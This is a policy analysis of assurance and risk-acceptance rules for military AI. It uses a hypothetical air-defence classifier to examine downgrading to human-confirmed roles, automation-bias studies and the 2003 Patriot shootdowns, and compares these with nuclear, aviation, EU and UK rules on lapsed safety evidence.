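Engineers start with a hazard, a condition that could lead to an accident. For the hypothetical air-defence battery, the hazard is that the classifier labels a friendly helicopter as a hostile drone and the battery fires on it. They then rate the severity of the worst result. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. The lower categories are critical, which includes accidents such as those causing permanent partial disability, then marginal and negligible.

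For hardware, the engineers combine severity with probability to get a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. A catastrophic accident that will probably happen during an item's life is a high risk. If its probability is below about one in a million, the risk is medium.

Past failures are a poor guide to how often a particular program will fail, so engineers replace probability with the software's degree of control, which they sort into five categories. The category and the severity together give a criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

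| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no planned and safe way to detect a fault and intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
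| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with independent safeguards in both cases | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information that an operator uses but need not act on to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous equipment nor supplies information that matters to safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

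The index sets the level of rigour, which is the minimum analysis and testing the software must receive. At index 1, the programme analyses the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carries out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, which need not be in-depth. Software at index 5 needs no further safety work once safety engineers confirm that it belongs there.

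If the programme has not specified or finished the required work, the index also determines the level of risk it records. Incomplete work counts as a high risk at index 1, serious at index 2, medium at index 3 and low at index 4. The programme manager, who answers for cost and schedule, must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that somebody can accept the risk, and must document the choice.

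Engineers use the results of completed work to reassess the original hazard, according to a presentation published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA). The software can still be unsafe after the work is finished. For example, in-depth tests of the classifier might show that it confuses helicopters with drones far too often.

### Who accepts the risk

The Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), specifies which official accepts each level of risk. The component acquisition executive, who heads buying for a military service or agency, accepts high risks. An official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs, accepts serious risks. The program manager accepts medium and low risks. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

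The middle rank is changing. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) made this change in the Air Force on 4 July 2026, so serious risks in Air Force programmes presumably go to the new executives.

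### The battery in four roles

The next table applies the procedure to the hypothetical battery. Severity is catastrophic throughout because, in any role that leads to firing, a mistaken shot could kill a helicopter's crew. Choosing a control category requires judgement, and the table shows the most natural one for each role.

| Role | Control category | Index | Minimum work | Risk if the work is incomplete | Who accepts it |
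|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous engagement | 1 | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth testing | High | Component acquisition executive |
| Confirmed engagement | 3 | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth testing | Serious | Program executive officer or successor |
| Cueing | 4 | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth testing | Medium | Program manager |
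| Shadow operation | 5 | 5 | None, once safety engineers confirm the category | None recorded | Nobody |

Autonomous engagement has an index of 1 in both category 1 and category 2 when an accident could kill someone. Engineers might argue for category 2 because an operator can abort a shot, but that would not change the index.

Confirmed engagement is harder to classify. Category 3 requires independent safeguards and more than one source of safety information. An operator who sees only the classifier's label and the image it came from has no independent source. An image blurred by sea haze may mislead both the operator and the classifier. Without a second source, such as radar or a radio reply from the aircraft, the role fits category 2 better. The index would then stay at 1 and the missing work would remain a high risk, even though an operator now approves every shot.

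Software belongs in category 3, even if it controls nothing, when it supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions. A cueing screen that marks an object "hostile" arguably does that. The case for category 4 is stronger if the screen only circles the object and leaves the operator to identify it. The programme could therefore move partway to a safer role by removing the word "hostile" from the display, or it could keep the word and claim category 4 anyway.

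Shadow operation qualifies for category 5 only while the classifier's outputs do not reach the crew. If operators can see the labels on a spare monitor during a raid, they may use them.

### What a downgrade leaves untested

How much of the missing evidence a downgrade makes unnecessary depends on which evidence it is. If the battery's engineers have finished everything except the code analysis, the programme must record a high risk for autonomous engagement. For confirmed engagement, the required work is already complete if category 3 applies.

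On the untested coast, however, the battery lacks relevant testing, and in-depth testing is compulsory at indices 1, 2 and 3, which include every firing or cueing role with catastrophic severity. If the engineers treat the coastal tests as outstanding, moving the classifier from autonomous engagement to cueing lowers the recorded risk from high to medium, but the programme still has to test the classifier against coastal birds and aircraft. Only shadow operation removes this requirement, and it also produces much of the data the tests need.

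Dropping the code analysis also saves less than it appears to when the software is a trained model. A classifier's behaviour depends mostly on numerical weights learned from its training images, and engineers can't tell from the code that runs those weights whether the classifier will mistake a gull for a drone. Dropping the analysis therefore removes little useful evidence, yet the recorded risk of incomplete work still falls from high to serious. For this kind of software, the case for confirmed engagement depends almost entirely on the operator.

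Old tests create another difficulty because the table for incomplete work applies to tasks that a program never specified or never finished. The inland tests are finished, so a program manager could say that no gap exists. A separate provision in the Department of Defense's standard covers this situation better. It requires the program office to keep looking for hazards after fielding and to take account of changes in software, users and missions. If a known hazard proves riskier than previously assessed, an official must accept the revised risk. A move to the coast should prompt that reassessment, but the provision sets no deadline and does not restrict the system until the decision is made.

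### A smaller role and a more junior official

Each step down the table also moves the decision to a lower-ranking official. This is usually sensible, because senior officials have limited time and a program manager is able to judge a low risk. It becomes a problem when the description of the system changes but the system remains just as dangerous.

A program manager who lacks the money for coastal tests could reclassify the battery from confirmed engagement to cueing. If the engineers accept the change, the missing tests become a medium risk. The manager can then accept that risk alone, without a program executive officer's approval or the formal concurrence of the users' representative. The lead systems engineer who applies the standard works for the manager. This can happen without bad faith, because the definitions leave room for honest disagreement and the budget gives everybody a reason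 to choose the smaller role.

The battery's crew might notice no difference. If they fired whenever the classifier displayed "hostile" and now fire whenever it draws a red circle, the risk to the helicopter is the same, and the programme has changed only who accepts that risk.

One remedy is to let the official who would accept the risk of the larger role decide whether the smaller one is genuine. In the example, the program executive officer would have to agree that the system's new role is really limited to cueing before the decision passed to the program manager. This would add one approval to each reclassification. It need not delay an urgent downgrade, because a commander could restrict the battery at once and keep the old risk level in force until the official had reviewed the change.

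### What a human check adds

The value of confirmed engagement can be written as a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the classifier labels a friendly aircraft hostile, and let *c* be the probability that the operator confirms the label when it is wrong. The probability that the battery fires on the aircraft is then:

*p* × *c*

Suppose the classifier mislabels one friendly aircraft in 100, and an operator working alone would mislabel one in 20. If their errors are independent, *c* is one in 20 and the battery fires on one friendly aircraft in 2,000. If haze makes the same aircraft hard for both to identify, *c* might be one in two, and the battery would fire on one in 200. If the operator confirms everything, the rate is one in 100, the same as in autonomous engagement.

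These numbers are invented, but they show why a programme needs to measure *c*. Tests of the classifier give *p*, and tests of an unaided operator give that operator's own error rate. The programme can find *c* only by showing wrong labels to operators and counting how many they accept.

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. An operator may act on a wrong recommendation, or may miss a danger because the system gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject automated advice even when there is good evidence for it. A downgrade has to guard against both, since an operator who ignores correct warnings will let hostile drones through.

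### Experiments with aircraft identification

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this question using a task much like the battery's. They recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then completed ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden.

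After each first answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right or wrong, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing. In some rounds participants received no advice. The researchers mainly measured how often people switched their answer.

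The probability of switching rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, as measured by an index of their knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated probability was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make an operator more compliant than no introduction, although the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone.

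Participants who were told that the algorithm advising them had been extensively tested switched only about 1.7 percentage points more often than those told it was still undergoing testing. When the adviser was still undergoing testing, people also switched more often for an algorithm than for a human. A commander considering a downgrade may be tempted to leave the classifier running and only warn the crew that its evidence is out of date. If crews behave like these participants, the warning will barely change how much they rely on the classifier.

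An important limit of this result is that participants did hardly better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds. People who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice, so switching answers in this experiment was not necessarily a mistake. A trained air-defence operator should have more to contribute.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to people closer to that description. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited from West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52% for the other group.

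The cadets switched in 6.5% of cases and the young civilians in 11.6%. (The rates in the study's summary statistics are higher, at 14% and 23%, with a similar gap between the groups.) Cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the civilians, who switched in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases.

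The researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves, to separate useful advice from harmful advice. The civilians followed the algorithm's wrong advice in 9% of trials. The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and trust algorithms more appropriately.

This is encouraging for confirmed engagement, but it does not show that military training causes the difference. The cadets volunteered in return for a little course credit, and the researchers surveyed them three years after the civilians. The cadets also knew more about AI and were much better at identifying the aircraft. Skill alone could explain much of their independence, since people who are confident of an answer have less reason to change it. None of the cadets was tired, under fire or responsible for a real aircraft.

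Work in other fields also suggests that the setting matters. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others, all of which had experts do tasks that matched their real work. The studies that found bias often used paid online workers with little stake in the result, and the ones that used experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the advice properly.

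An operator at the battery has every incentive to check but may not have time. A system's accuracy can also make people less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A crew that has watched the classifier perform well inland for a year may therefore be slow to doubt it on the coast.

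### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a friendly aircraft, a British Tornado, and killed its crew of two. Commanders then ordered Patriot crews to put their launchers on standby, so a crew had to bring a launcher back to readiness before it could fire. A Patriot later shot down a second friendly aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, and killed its pilot.

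Horowitz and Kahn trace both accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" equipment, which is meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe several human and machine failures happening together, including an error by an automated decision aid and the crews' habit of leaving the system on its automated settings.

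The standby order was a kind of downgrade that kept the Patriot in service but added a human step before a launch. It failed to prevent the second shootdown, and its design helps explain why such an order can fail. Standby affects whether a launcher is ready to fire, but it doesn't correct how the system identifies aircraft. A crew will ready its launchers when the screen shows an incoming threat. Faulty identification produces false threats on the screen, so the restriction is likely to end when the crew most needs it.

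If an air-defence system stays in automatic firing mode while its launchers are on standby, the order to make them ready may be the last human decision before a missile is launched. A crew that believes it is only preparing to fire could in effect be giving permission to fire. For the hypothetical battery, a downgrade to confirmed engagement should therefore disable automatic firing, so that making the launchers ready again cannot also restore the battery's old role.

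The accident shows that adding a human step is not enough when the people who take that step rely on the same faulty information. This one accident does not show that standby orders are useless, because the order may have prevented an unknown number of other shootdowns.

People can also wrongly reject a system's correct output. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 even though, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. Under extreme stress, the crew relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Giving them more control would not have helped. Before making human judgement its fallback, a programme needs evidence of how good that judgement is in the conditions in which the crew will use it.

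### What must be true of the crew

A downgrade that relies on people needs enough staff, but AI systems often reduce staff numbers, which can make the old way of working impossible to restore. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 American units of 20 people using the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If such a unit had to stop relying on the software, it would have to handle far fewer targets or approve the software's recommendations without checking them properly. A programme should therefore decide how much work the smaller role can support and either keep the extra staff available or reduce the workload along with the role.

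The operator also needs enough time for each decision. Suppose a drone approaches the hypothetical battery at 40 metres a second. The classifier starts to label it at two kilometres, and the battery must destroy it before it comes within 400 metres. The drone covers those 1,600 metres in 40 seconds. If the classifier needs five seconds and the interceptor needs 15 to reach the drone, the operator has 20 seconds to decide.

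At ten seconds per decision, one operator can check two objects in the time available. If four arrive together, two will not be properly checked. A second operator would make it possible to check four objects, but not eight. The programme should make this calculation for the largest raid it expects, because an average day could suggest that one operator has plenty of time. If there are too few operators for that raid, they will confirm engagements without properly checking them, or hostile drones will get through while they are still checking.

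Crews need to be able to identify aircraft unaided before a downgrade, because they can't learn to during a raid. A crew that has spent months supervising autonomous engagement may have had little practice at this. In the nine-country experiment, people who did better during practice were less likely to change their answers in response to advice, and the better-practised cadets changed theirs least. Both results fit the idea that skill supports independent judgement, though neither proves it. The safest course is to train crews in the smaller role from the beginning and have them work in it regularly, even when the classifier is performing well.

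Operators also need to know how much to trust the system. Richard and colleagues point out that people can adjust their reliance properly only if they know how well the system performs. This is a particular problem when evidence is out of date. The coastal crew can no longer use the inland trials to judge how often the classifier is wrong, and the crew's check is now the main protection against its mistakes. Until new tests are available, the crew needs an independent source of information and a rule against firing on the classifier's label alone.

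The safety standard ranks procedures and training as the least effective way to reduce a risk, below changes to the design, engineered safety features and warning devices. When an accident could be catastrophic or critical, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. An order to "confirm every shot" is a procedure, and it is easier to forget or bypass under pressure than an engineered feature such as a firing circuit that stays open until the operator has entered an identification from a second source.

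A programme can test most of these conditions in an exercise. It would put the crew in the smaller role, send a realistic number of objects towards the battery and insert some wrong labels without telling the operators which ones. The examiners would count the wrong labels operators accept, the correct ones they reject, and the objects nobody checks in time. Those results are assurance evidence for the smaller role. Like all such evidence, they need an expiry date, because crews change and skills fade.

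If the crew fails the exercise, the battery needs a fallback that depends less on their attention. The commander could narrow the sector in which the battery may fire, or route friendly helicopters around that sector. Both measures protect the helicopters even when the classifier and the operator make the same mistake.

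## How do nuclear power, aviation and civil AI law act when evidence lapses?

An American nuclear plant that misses a scheduled safety test must, after a grace period, treat the equipment as if it had failed. The plant's licence already states what the operators must do next and how long they have. Neither JSP 936 nor Directive 3000.09 contains anything like this. Airlines apply a similar rule to automatic landing and a looser one to engine failures on long flights. European and British law on civil AI creates strong powers to stop a system, but mostly relies on somebody noticing a danger and deciding to act.

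### Conditions in a reactor's licence

Every American power reactor's licence includes technical specifications, a set of limits and test requirements. The regulation that governs them, 10 CFR 50.36, dates from 1968. According to eCFR's *Technical specifications*, the government's online text of the regulation, engineers derive the specifications from the plant's safety analysis report. That report explains why the plant would survive a given set of accidents, and the specifications turn its assumptions into conditions that operators can check.

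Some of these conditions are safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that contain radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds one, the operators must shut it down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives permission. Automatic protective devices are set to correct the problem before the reactor reaches the limit.

A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of function or performance that a nuclear plant's equipment must have for the plant to run safely. It is the most useful of these conditions for AI because it can apply when nothing has visibly gone wrong. A reactor may run smoothly for weeks while a backup pump is broken. When a limiting condition is not met, the operators must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy the plant's specifications permit.

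The regulation also specifies what needs a limiting condition. The list covers the instruments that detect serious damage to the reactor's cooling circuit, the equipment that the plant mainly relies on to limit an accident, and anything that experience or a risk calculation has shown to be significant for public safety. It also includes the variables and operating restrictions that form the starting conditions for the accident analysis, and this category is the most relevant to AI. For the battery, these would be the assumptions in its assurance case, such as daylight, the software version and the kinds of aircraft in the trials.

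### When a plant misses a test

Plants base their specifications on templates such as the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) for Westinghouse reactors. The template pairs each limiting condition with surveillance requirements, which are tests, calibrations or inspections that staff must perform at a stated frequency. Under a general rule, SR 3.0.1, a plant fails to meet the limiting condition if it fails a surveillance test or does not perform the test on time. Staff cannot avoid this by postponing a test they know the equipment would fail, because the NRC treats a known failure as a failed test even if nobody has run the test.

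Two provisions soften the rule. SR 3.0.2 lets staff extend the interval between most tests by up to 25%, so a check due every 12 hours may be done after 15. If someone discovers that a test is later than that, SR 3.0.3 lets staff wait up to 24 hours or the test's normal interval, whichever is longer, from the time of discovery before declaring the condition unmet.

The allowed delay can be long. Suppose a plant has to check every 92 days that its control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction, move freely. The 25% extension gives staff 115 days. If they notice on day 120 that nobody did the check, they may have another 92 days to do it.

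Several rules limit the use of this delay. Operators may use it only if they reasonably expect the equipment to pass. If the delay exceeds 24 hours, the plant must evaluate the risk and manage any it finds. If the equipment then fails the test, or the delay runs out, the operators must immediately declare the condition unmet. Under the NRC's explanatory text for the Crystal River plant in Florida, staff should perform the missed test at the first reasonable opportunity and should not use the delay for convenience to extend the interval between tests. When the industry asked for changes to the provision, Davis (2000) promised in *Missed Surveillance Requirements* that plants would enter every missed test in their corrective action programmes.

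The requirement for a reasonable expectation of passing matters most for AI. If the battery's trials unit missed its monthly test because of a broken server, and neither the software nor the surroundings had changed, the unit would have good grounds to expect a pass, and a few days' grace would do little harm. Nobody has such grounds on the untested coast, so a rule copied from SR 3.0.3 would give the battery no grace there and start the downgrade at once.

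### Actions and deadlines

The specifications also list the actions operators must take when a limiting condition is not met. In one NRC worked example, a plant loses one subsystem and has seven days to restore it. If it misses that deadline, the operators must bring the reactor to hot standby, in which it no longer produces power, within six hours and to cold shutdown within 36 hours. A plant that has adopted an approved programme may calculate a longer repair time, up to 30 days, based on the current risk, but must recalculate whenever its condition changes.

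Many of the actions restrict the reactor without stopping it. The following examples come from the Westinghouse template.

| Problem | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator of control-rod position fails in a group | Check the rod's position with other detectors, or reduce power to 50% | 8 hours |
| More than one indicator fails in the same group | Put the control rods under manual control, then repair the indicators until at most one is out | Immediately for manual control; 24 hours for the repair |
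| One rod is out of line with its group | Confirm that the reactor can still be shut down safely, reduce power to 75%, and reassess the safety analyses | 1 hour, 2 hours and 5 days |
| The core's measured reactivity differs from the prediction by more than 1% | Re-evaluate the core design and safety analysis, and set suitable operating restrictions | 7 days |

In each case, operators who miss the deadline must bring the reactor to hot standby within six hours. Another provision requires them to cut power by at least 1% for every 1% by which a measure of peak heat in the core exceeds its limit.

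The last row of the table is the closest to a shortfall in assurance evidence. It can apply even when no equipment has broken. The engineers' model of the core has made a poor prediction, and the plant has a week to find out whether the safety analysis still holds. A programme could write the same rule for the battery by recording, before deployment, how often it expects the classifier to label objects "unknown". If the rate on the coast were three times the prediction, engineers would have a fixed number of days to explain the difference. If they could not explain it in that time, the battery would move to a smaller role.

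The template also has a general rule, LCO 3.0.3, for when a condition fails and no listed action fits. The operators must start to act within one hour and reach hot standby within seven, a cooler shutdown state within 13 and cold shutdown within 37. This partly answers the objection that nobody can predict every way in which evidence will fall short, because a programme can set one cautious response in advance for all the cases it did not predict.

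Operators may also bring equipment back into service solely to test whether it works. Shadow operation serves a similar purpose for the classifier.

### Why a plant gets time, and why stopping has risks

A plant can run for seven days with a broken subsystem because a duplicate still works. The NRC explains that the specifications generally require every duplicate safety component to work, so that no single failure disables a safety function. When a component fails, the plant loses that margin, and the deadline limits how long it can run without it. The battery has only one classifier. Unless a radar or an attentive operator can catch the classifier's errors, the battery would have no protection against them during a week of continued autonomous engagement, so the nuclear deadlines don't justify allowing one.

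Shutting down a reactor can itself be risky. The NRC's *Issue 59* compared the risk of shutting down with degraded safety equipment with the risk of continuing to operate. The danger in both cases was a loss of feedwater, the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, while the emergency cooling was impaired. The result of the comparison depended mainly on how likely the shutdown was to cause that loss.

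The comparison can be simplified. Let *q* be the probability that shutting down causes a loss of feedwater, *λ* the yearly rate at which a running reactor loses it anyway, and *t* the repair time in years. If the emergency cooling is equally impaired either way, shutting down is riskier when:

*q* > *λ* × *t*

The NRC used a rate of 0.58 losses a year. For a seven-day repair, *λ* × *t* is 0.58 × 7 ÷ 365, or about 0.011, so shutting down would be riskier if its chance of upsetting the feedwater exceeded about 1.1%. For a 30-day repair, the threshold is about 4.8%. This calculation leaves out other accidents and assumes that the repair succeeds, but it shows why a long gap in protection justifies a shutdown more easily than a short one. A programme can make the same comparison for the battery by weighing the chance that its crew misses a drone without the classifier against the harm the classifier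 might do while engineers run the overdue tests.

### Departing from the licence in an emergency

Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a nuclear plant may depart from its technical specifications in an emergency. The NRC's *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency*, which proposed the rule, described it as clarifying that plants could take reasonable action when they needed it immediately. Part 53, a newer set of reactor regulations, contains the same power. It allows such action only when it is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

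NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that, under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator is the most junior person who may approve the departure. Senior operators work in the control room, so a plant can get a decision within minutes from somebody who has passed an examination on that reactor. A senior operator may break a rule to protect the public, but not to prevent lost revenue or to meet the grid's need for electricity.

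Two other routes cover different circumstances. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes how the agency's staff may choose not to enforce a limiting condition during an unanticipated, temporary breach. Leaving the decision to the regulator makes sense when there is time to ask. Part 53 separately allows plants to depart from their licences in a national security emergency. According to eCFR, a law passed by Congress, or an order or directive, must first establish the emergency, so a plant manager cannot declare one. This separation is useful for military AI, where "operational necessity" could otherwise cover a heavy workload as well as a raid in progress.

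### Inspection and the rules under revision

Nuclear plant staff run the surveillance tests themselves, so the system depends on their honesty and on outside checks. The NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), in effect since July, requires inspectors to examine at least 30 to 35 tests a year at most sites, including tests after maintenance. Inspectors see only a sample, but plant staff are not the only ones who choose it, and the results go on record.

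The NRC is rewriting many of its regulations under a 2025 executive order. In July 2026 it proposed more than 550 pages of changes. *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) summarises 17 main provisions, none of which concerns limiting conditions. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) outlines a second proposal, which would make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible and revise the reporting of non-emergency events. The licensing change matters here because the emergency departure relies on the judgement of licensed staff.

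Early site permits settle most questions about a location before a company applies to build there, and they now expire after at most 20 years. The NRC's July proposal would remove the permit's expiry date but keep a 20-year limit on information that can become outdated, such as data on earthquakes and population, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. This is close to Srivastava's idea of attaching an expiry date to each piece of evidence.

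In October the NRC also finalised a rule that lets companies support commercial licence applications with data from reactor demonstrations run by the energy and defence departments. According to gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, the agency still evaluates the safety of each commercial project independently. The same caution would apply to the battery's inland trials.

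### Aircraft that lose their automatic-landing status

Suitably equipped airliners can land automatically in fog too thick for a pilot to land by eye. An airline needs approval for these landings and has to keep each aircraft in the necessary condition. An aircraft loses its low-visibility status if it goes longer than a set period without a satisfactory automatic landing, or an accepted ground test in its place. The period depends on the airline's approved maintenance programme.

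An aircraft that loses the status is downgraded. It may still carry passengers and land in clearer weather, but its crew cannot use the lowest visibility limits. The lack of a recent success is enough to remove the status, even if nobody has shown that the autopilot is faulty. Getting the status back is usually easy, since a crew can make a practice automatic landing on a clear day and record the result. The rule disrupts flights mostly on foggy days, when an aircraft without the status may have to divert.

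One good landing is enough here because the manufacturer showed during certification, through analysis and many trials, that a working system almost never fails. The periodic landing only confirms that this aircraft's equipment still works, and would be weak evidence of reliability by itself. A battery could use a similar check to confirm that its camera and software still work, for instance by having the classifier label a set of known images each morning. Passing would not show that the classifier can recognise coastal aircraft, because no earlier trials established that.

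### Engine shutdowns and long flights

A twin-engined airliner that loses an engine over an ocean must reach an airport on the other. Regulators therefore limit how far such an aircraft may fly from the nearest suitable airport, measured as flying time on one engine. The evidence that the engines are reliable enough is the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of shutdowns per 1,000 hours of engine operation. Airlines permitted longer diversions must keep this rate below a stricter limit. The limits differ between authorities, and between a single airline's fleet and the world fleet, so anyone adopting one should take it from the regulation in force.

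In the United States, an airline that exceeds its limit must review its operations for common causes and systemic errors, then report its findings and corrective action to the regulator within a fixed time. The airline keeps its permission during the review unless the regulator restricts it. If the rate is high across the world fleet, the manufacturer must also give operators the information they need to reduce it.

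An automatic loss of permission would be hard to justify for a small airline, because one unlucky shutdown could put it over a limit that a large airline would exceed only after several. If an airline has ten twin-engined aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year, its engines run for 80,000 hours in total, and each shutdown adds 0.0125 to its annual rate per 1,000 engine hours. For an airline with 100 such aircraft, each shutdown adds only 0.00125. Reviewers can also check whether a bird strike or poor maintenance caused a shutdown, which the rate doesn't show.

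The two aviation rules suit different kinds of evidence. An overdue landing can trigger an automatic downgrade because the fact is simple and the aircraft can easily regain its status. A shutdown rate is uncertain and changes slowly, so it leads to an investigation instead. Military AI needs both kinds of rule. The battery could move to confirmed engagement automatically when a test expired, while a small rise in its measured error rate would first prompt a review with a short deadline.

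### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of an AI system, usually the company that develops it, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include some used in employment, policing and critical infrastructure.

A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A gap in the evidence can trigger this duty because the Act requires testing, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. A system whose documentation no longer supports its stated accuracy may therefore be non-compliant even if it has harmed nobody.

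The deployer has a narrower duty. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer who discovered only that a hiring program's tests were three years old might conclude that this duty did not yet apply.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can investigate a system that presents a risk. If they find that it breaks the Act's requirements, they can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline. If the company does nothing, the authority may itself restrict or prohibit the system. The Act therefore names a body that can stop a system against its owner's wishes, whereas JSP 936 does not.

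The Act does not require regular decisions on whether a system may keep operating. *AI Deployment Authorisation* criticises its conformity assessments as episodic and based on documents, with no standard way to use new test results to update such a decision. It proposes a permit with an expiry date, which an authority could grant, refuse or grant with conditions such as a mandatory human veto. For safety-critical uses, the permit would also require the lower end of each score's confidence interval to exceed the threshold, so too little evidence would count against a system even if its average score was good. The proposal comes from a single author and no regulator has backed it, but the criticism is fair, because a high-risk AI system under the Act can run until somebody finds a reason to stop it, while a nuclear plant must keep passing tests to run.

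These rules do not bind armed forces directly. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them. A system that a defence ministry also uses for civilian purposes can still fall within it. The Act applies in stages, and the EU has reopened the timetable for high-risk systems since adopting it, so readers should check the consolidated text for the current dates.

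### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs the government's authorisation before anyone may legally treat it as self-driving. It must pass a self-driving test, which requires that it can travel autonomously, safely and lawfully. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle's self-driving features may operate, much as a role does for a military system. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

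The Secretary of State for Transport may vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Grounds include a breach of its requirements, a vehicle that no longer passes the self-driving test, and certain traffic infractions. The power to vary is the most relevant to a downgrade, because the minister can remove motorways or night driving from the authorisation and leave the rest in place. Companies normally receive notice and a chance to respond, with a quicker procedure for urgent cases.

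The test applies continuously, so a minister could act without waiting for a crash if evidence showed that a software update had made a vehicle less safe. But the Act does not require the minister to use this power by a certain date. If the ministry is slow or the evidence is disputed, the vehicle stays on the road. Much will also depend on the regulations made under the Act, which must supply the detailed requirements.

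### The regimes against the seven parts

| Part | Reactor specifications | Automatic landing | Engine shutdown rates | EU AI Act | Automated Vehicles Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Failed or missed test, or an unmet condition | No satisfactory landing or accepted test within the period | Rate above the limit | Non-compliance, or reason to suspect a risk | Breach, failure of the self-driving test or certain infractions |
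| Source of the measurement | Plant staff; inspectors check a sample | The airline's records | Airline and manufacturer reports | Provider, deployer and authorities | Company data and government investigation |
| Decision-holder | Operators, who carry out a fixed action | The airline, which applies a fixed rule | The aviation regulator | Provider, deployer or surveillance authority | The Secretary of State |
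| Default action | The written restriction, then shutdown | Higher visibility limits | Review, with permission continuing | None unless somebody recognises a problem | None; authorisation continues |
| Deadline | Usually hours or days | The end of the period | A fixed time for the report | Immediately or without undue delay; authorities can set a date | None for the decision to act |
| Override | Senior operator in an emergency; otherwise the NRC | None for ordinary operations | The regulator may leave permission in place | None for the deployer's duty to suspend | The minister may decline to act |
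| Restoration | A passed test; NRC approval after a safety limit | A satisfactory landing or accepted test | Corrective action | Correction of the fault or risk | The minister's decision |

Only the reactor specifications are definite about all seven parts. The two AI laws are closer to the defence rules than to the nuclear ones, because the AI laws and the defence rules both let the system keep running if nobody acts. But the AI laws are better than the defence rules at naming who can stop it. Outside authorities can use that kind of power forcefully, as regulators did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX and when California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits.

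### What carries over to military AI

A military programme can adopt the treatment of missed tests almost unchanged. If the battery's evidence expires without being renewed, the programme should assume that the evidence no longer supports the role. This puts the burden on the people who want to keep using the system, as Haddon-Cave's principle requires. The programme can also adopt the written actions, particularly those that reduce power or move a function to manual control, and the general rule for unforeseen cases.

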